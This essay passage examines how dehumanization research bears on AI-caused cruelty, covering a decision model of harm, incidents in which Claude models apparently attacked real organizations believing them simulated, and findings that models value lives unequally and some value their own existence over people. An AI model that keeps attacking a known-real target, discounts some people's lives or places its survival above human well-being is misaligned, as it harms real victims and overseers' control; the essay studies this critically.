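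A well-designed system might serve what its principal would want after careful reflection, instead of what he demands in anger. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons to doubt that this would help. A fanatic may reject the idea that learning more should change his mind, and may wish he were even more devout. This seems plausible for some fanatics, but the same essay says that many are capable of reform. A system guided by what its principals would want on reflection might therefore help some of them overcome their hatred.

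The comparison with misaligned AI depends on several probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a superintelligent system is equally likely to be obedient or misaligned. If a fanatic or sadist gains control of an obedient system in 2 cases out of 100, and uses it to create suffering for its own sake in a tenth of those, the probability of cruelty through an obedient system is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001. Cruelty by a misaligned system would be equally likely if 1 misaligned system in 500 wanted people to suffer.

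If indifference is by far the most common result of misalignment, the true share could be well below 1 in 500, and the essay would be right about the most likely source of cruelty. The share could be higher if models often inherit punitive characters from human text or if competitive training often makes them spiteful. The comparison also leaves out suffering that a misaligned system might cause through threats or as a side effect.

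A future AI system could refuse to torture anyone, whoever gave the order, without being misaligned. Today's AI assistants already refuse some requests. The essay recommends giving certain principles priority over the wishes of company executives and government officials, so that a system would not help them stage a coup. It also proposes a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any being that can feel.

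The same safeguards that let a system refuse a tyrant could also let it refuse a developer who is trying to correct a mistake in its values. A narrow rule against torture carries less of this risk than a broad instruction to do what is right, because developers would rarely need to override it. But a fanatic who controlled the training process could leave the rule out, so the protection would still depend on who controlled training.

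## Dehumanization

On the usual account of human atrocities, propaganda leads soldiers and bystanders to see the victims as less than human, which makes it easier to harm them or to let others do it. Similarly, a fanatic could get an AI system that refuses to hurt people to harm his victims, without retraining it, if he persuaded it that they were not really people.

The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanization. *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) explains that Haslam and his colleagues had people rate traits on how well they set humans apart from other species and on how characteristic they are of humans. Animalistic dehumanization denies a group traits rated as setting humans apart, such as rationality and moral sensibility, which likens its members to animals. Mechanistic dehumanization denies people traits rated as characteristic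 of humans, such as warmth and emotional depth, which likens them to objects or machines.

According to the standard account, perpetrators perceive their victims as similar to something non-human, and this perception weakens the natural inhibition against hurting people. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith calls dehumanization "a psychological lubricant for the machinery of violence". If the metaphor is right, dehumanization makes killing easier, but a perpetrator still needs a reason to kill, such as greed or an order.

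Dehumanization does not require ill will. *Humanism* (Manne, 2016) discusses a story from the philosopher Raimond Gaita about a woman who had recently lost a child. While watching a documentary about the Vietnam War, she leaned forward to hear a Vietnamese mother grieving for her child, then sat back and said, "But it is different for them. They can simply have more." She wished the Vietnamese mother no harm, but she did not believe that the mother's grief could be as deep as her own.

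### Harm for money and harm as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested whether the standard account holds for every kind of violence. They defined dehumanization narrowly, as failing to recognize that someone has a mind that can plan and can feel pain, love or anger. They call violence instrumental when people commit it to get something else, and moral when they commit it because the victims seem to deserve it. Moral violence includes vengeance and much of what fanatics do. They ran five online experiments with 1,365 Americans.

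In the first two studies, people rated how much they approved of various kinds of harm and how much of a mind they saw in the victims. People who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39). For executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers, there was almost no correlation (−0.01). People also approved more of drone strikes if they saw less of a mind in the Iraqi civilians killed by accident (−0.34), but approval had no clear link to how much of a mind they saw in the targeted terrorists (0.11, which could easily be chance).

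In the third experiment, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or to punish him for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a "man", while others read that he was John, aged 29, ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to break his thumb for money was 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John. Willingness to break it as punishment hardly differed (4.04 for the anonymous man and 4.13 for John).

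The last two experiments reversed the order. Participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because he was evil, and then rated his mental capacities from 1 to 5. Others rated the same stranger without imagining any harm.

| Stranger | Rating without imagined harm | Rating after imagined harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, awake (harm for $10) | 4.46 | 3.91 |
| Evil, awake (harm as punishment) | 3.78 | 3.98 |
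| Ordinary, asleep (harm for $10) | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Evil, asleep (harm as punishment) | 2.98 | 3.60 |

People who imagined hurting an ordinary stranger for money saw less of a mind in him afterwards, while those who imagined punishing an evil man in his sleep saw more of one, perhaps because there is little point in punishing someone who cannot understand the punishment. The other two differences could be due to chance. Rai and colleagues conclude that dehumanization makes people apathetic about suffering but does not make them want to cause it. They suggest that when the Nazis compared Jews to rats, the main effect may have been to reduce the German public's sympathy rather than to increase Nazi officials' hatred.

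The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The participants did not hurt anyone, and they earned 25 cents each. Laboratory animals are not human, so seeing less of a mind in them is not dehumanization. In the thumb experiment, the description mattered more when the motive was money than when it was punishment, but a difference that large would appear by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Calling someone "a man" also makes him anonymous more than it denies his humanity.

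### Whether cruelty needs a human victim

Several critics have reached a similar conclusion from history and everyday life. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues, according to Philosophy Talk's *The Psychology of Cruelty*, that humiliation and torture require the perpetrator to recognize the victim's humanity. Many men who attack women, for example, feel disrespected by them, which requires seeing them as people. Manne adds that only a human being can be a rival or a traitor in the full sense, so seeing someone as human can give a person more reason to hurt them. Over notes that the same Nazi pamphlets that called Jews parasites also called them swindlers and thieves, accusations that only make sense against people. She adds that comparisons with animals are not always insults, since American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag.

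Defenders of the standard account reply that perpetrators often mean what they say. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, combined 120 studies with 128,022 participants to test whether dehumanization is just strong dislike. Many of these studies had people rate how "evolved" a group is, using a picture of an ape gradually becoming an upright man. When the analysis included both attitudes, a rise of one standard deviation in dehumanization went with a rise of 0.30 standard deviations in support for violence, compared with 0.04 for dislike.

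Most of the older studies measured dislike only as cold feelings, so Landry and colleagues also asked about hatred, disgust and other hostile attitudes when they surveyed seven groups, including Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians. Dehumanization still predicted support for extreme violence in every group. The researchers then asked 1,180 people what they had meant by rating an enemy group's humanity at 70 or less out of 100, and 59 per cent said they meant it literally. These surveys measured opinions about violence, though, and few studies have linked dehumanization to actual mass killing, as *Dehumanization and mass violence* points out.

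Another reply is that "human" has two meanings. Phillips, in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, describes an experiment in which people tended to agree that an evil man was biologically human but "not a true human after all", and that a kind alien was a true human. A Nazi could therefore have believed that Jews were both criminals and subhuman. Bloom objects that calling anybody evil would then count as dehumanizing them. Phillips answers that people rated a man with moral failings as less ideal than a morally perfect man but more truly human, so "true human" does not simply mean "good". But if people are judged not truly human mainly because they lack good values, this kind of dehumanization is close to moral condemnation and would tend to accompany vengeance or ideological hatred.

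Much of the dispute is about definitions, since someone can rate his enemies as barely evolved and still be sure that they feel pain. The two sides are closer on the narrow definition, which is seeing less of a mind in victims. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham report in *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018) that their critics accept that this leads to apathy, which makes it easier to harm victims for gain. The evidence on punishment is more mixed. Bastian, Denson and Haslam found in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (2013) that people who dehumanized offenders chose harsher punishments, whether or not they were also outraged. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* instead attributes the effect to seeing offenders as having bad traits.

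### What an AI system would have to lose

If dehumanization works by removing an inhibition, it can affect only agents that have one. An indifferent AI system has no such inhibition and would already regard people much as a factory farmer regards chickens. But developers train today's assistants to avoid harm, and an assistant could lose that restraint if it came to believe that its victims could not suffer.

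Suppose a certain act would gain an agent *G* and cause *S* units of suffering if the target is real and able to feel. The agent thinks this has probability *q*, and it counts each unit of suffering as a loss of *w*. It will do the act if

*G* > *w* × *q* × *S*.

Dehumanization, in the narrow sense, lowers *q*. The table uses invented figures, with *S* at 100.

| Agent | Harms the target to gain 10 | Harms the target at a cost of 10 |
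|---|---|---|
| Averse to suffering (*w* = 0.5) | Only if *q* is below 0.2 | Never |
| Indifferent (*w* = 0) | Always | Never |
| Cruel (*w* = −0.5) | Always | Only if *q* is above 0.2 |

An agent that is averse to suffering becomes more dangerous when it believes its target is unreal, while a cruel agent becomes less dangerous. Rai and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who saw less of a mind in a stranger they imagined hurting for money and more of one in a sleeping man they imagined punishing. Researchers could test AI systems for this by telling a model that its target is only a simulation and seeing whether it becomes more willing to do harm. It would be more worrying if the model lost interest in hurting the target, because that would suggest it had wanted real suffering.

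### Real targets mistaken for simulations

Models spend much of their training and testing in simulated settings, so they may assume that a real target is part of an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such cases. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations, three in total. The models were looking for a hidden piece of text in a hacking exercise. Their instructions said that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test had left them connected.

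The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, and it carried on anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
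- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it noticed that the company's account had nothing to do with the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

These incidents give some support to the idea that models treat real targets as simulated. Mythos 5 went ahead only after dismissing the possibility that its actions were real, and the research model stopped once it believed they were. We would expect both from an agent whose restraint depends on *q*. Opus 4.7 does not fit this pattern, because it continued after it knew the target was real. Anthropic explains that Opus 4.7 took the real company to be part of the challenge, but the descriptions of the individual runs give that reasoning for only two of the four. Anthropic also warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

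The incidents do not show that models dehumanize people. The models attacked computers, and none of the reasoning Anthropic reports is about whether anyone could suffer. Their mistake was also understandable, because their instructions contained a false statement and hacking exercises often include realistic details.

Mythos 5's reasoning does resemble one human pattern. People who imagined hurting a stranger for $10 came to see him as having less of a mind, and Mythos 5 concluded on weak evidence that its target was a simulation, a belief that allowed it to finish its task. A single run cannot show whether the task biased its judgment. Researchers could test this by giving models the same clues when their task does not depend on whether the target is real, and checking whether they still conclude that it is a simulation.

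Even an unbiased model could make this mistake. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of the situations it has met was real, and it now sees evidence that is 50 times as likely in a real situation as in a simulated one. The chance that the situation is real is then 50 in 1,049, or about 5 per cent. According to the table above, an agent averse to suffering would go ahead at that probability.

A fanatic could exploit an obedient AI system by telling it that a city's inhabitants were characters in a war game. Anthropic's testers accidentally misled their models, and the models believed them for most of each run. The best defense may be restraint that does not depend on whether the system thinks its surroundings are real. Anthropic takes a step in this direction when it says that Mythos 5 should have behaved better whatever it thought about its surroundings, and that it will train its models to do better.

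### Unequal lives

A model can believe that all its possible victims are real and still care less about some of them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much language models value outcomes such as a certain number of lives in a particular country. It reports that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the research group behind the paper, adds that some models valued their own continued existence above the well-being of certain people.

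The method can make small differences look enormous. It assumes that the value of *N* lives rises with the logarithm of *N*. In the simplest version, that value is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how much the number of lives matters and *b* depends on the country. The number of lives in the lower-ranked country that the model treats as equal to one life in the other is then

*e*^(*d*/*a*),

where *d* is the difference between the two values of *b*. If *d* is 0.6 and *a* is 1, the answer is about 1.8 lives. If the model pays less attention to numbers, so that *a* is 0.2, the same difference gives about 20 lives. A striking exchange rate may therefore mean mostly that the model hardly distinguishes ten deaths from a hundred.

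Hypothetical choices are also sensitive to wording, as the experiments with economic games showed. A more informative test would give a model a real task, such as dividing a relief budget between two countries with the same needs, and check whether it shortchanges one of them. GPT-4o is also an old model, so current models may not rank countries the same way.

The same questions arise for animals and for digital minds, if any computer programs can suffer. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* reports that participants who came to see animals as more able to feel were less willing to harm them for gain, though the overall effect was statistically uncertain. An AI system might care about animals but give them little weight. Another might give full weight to any mind that suffers but doubt that programs can suffer. More evidence about what programs feel could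 change the second system's behavior, but it would do little to change a system that gave digital minds no weight.

The number of victims also matters. Suppose a system with *w* at 0.5 gives each simulated worker a 1 per cent chance of being able to suffer. With *S* at 100 per worker, hurting one counts as a loss of 0.5, and hurting a million counts as a loss of 500,000. If the system rounded 1 per cent down to zero, it would count no loss in either case.

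None of these rankings amounts to a wish to harm. A doctor with one dose of medicine may give it to a child before an old man without wanting the old man to die. Similarly, a model that values American lives at a tenth of Pakistani lives still counts an American's death as a loss. If its *w* were 0.5 for Pakistanis and 0.05 for Americans, it would refuse to cause a Pakistani 100 units of suffering for a gain of 10, because it would count that suffering as a loss of 50. It would cause an American the same suffering, because it would count the loss as only 5. The low-ranked group is therefore in more danger whenever hurting its members is useful. To find out whether a model also wanted that group to suffer, researchers could offer it a choice between hurting an American and hurting nobody, with nothing to gain either way.
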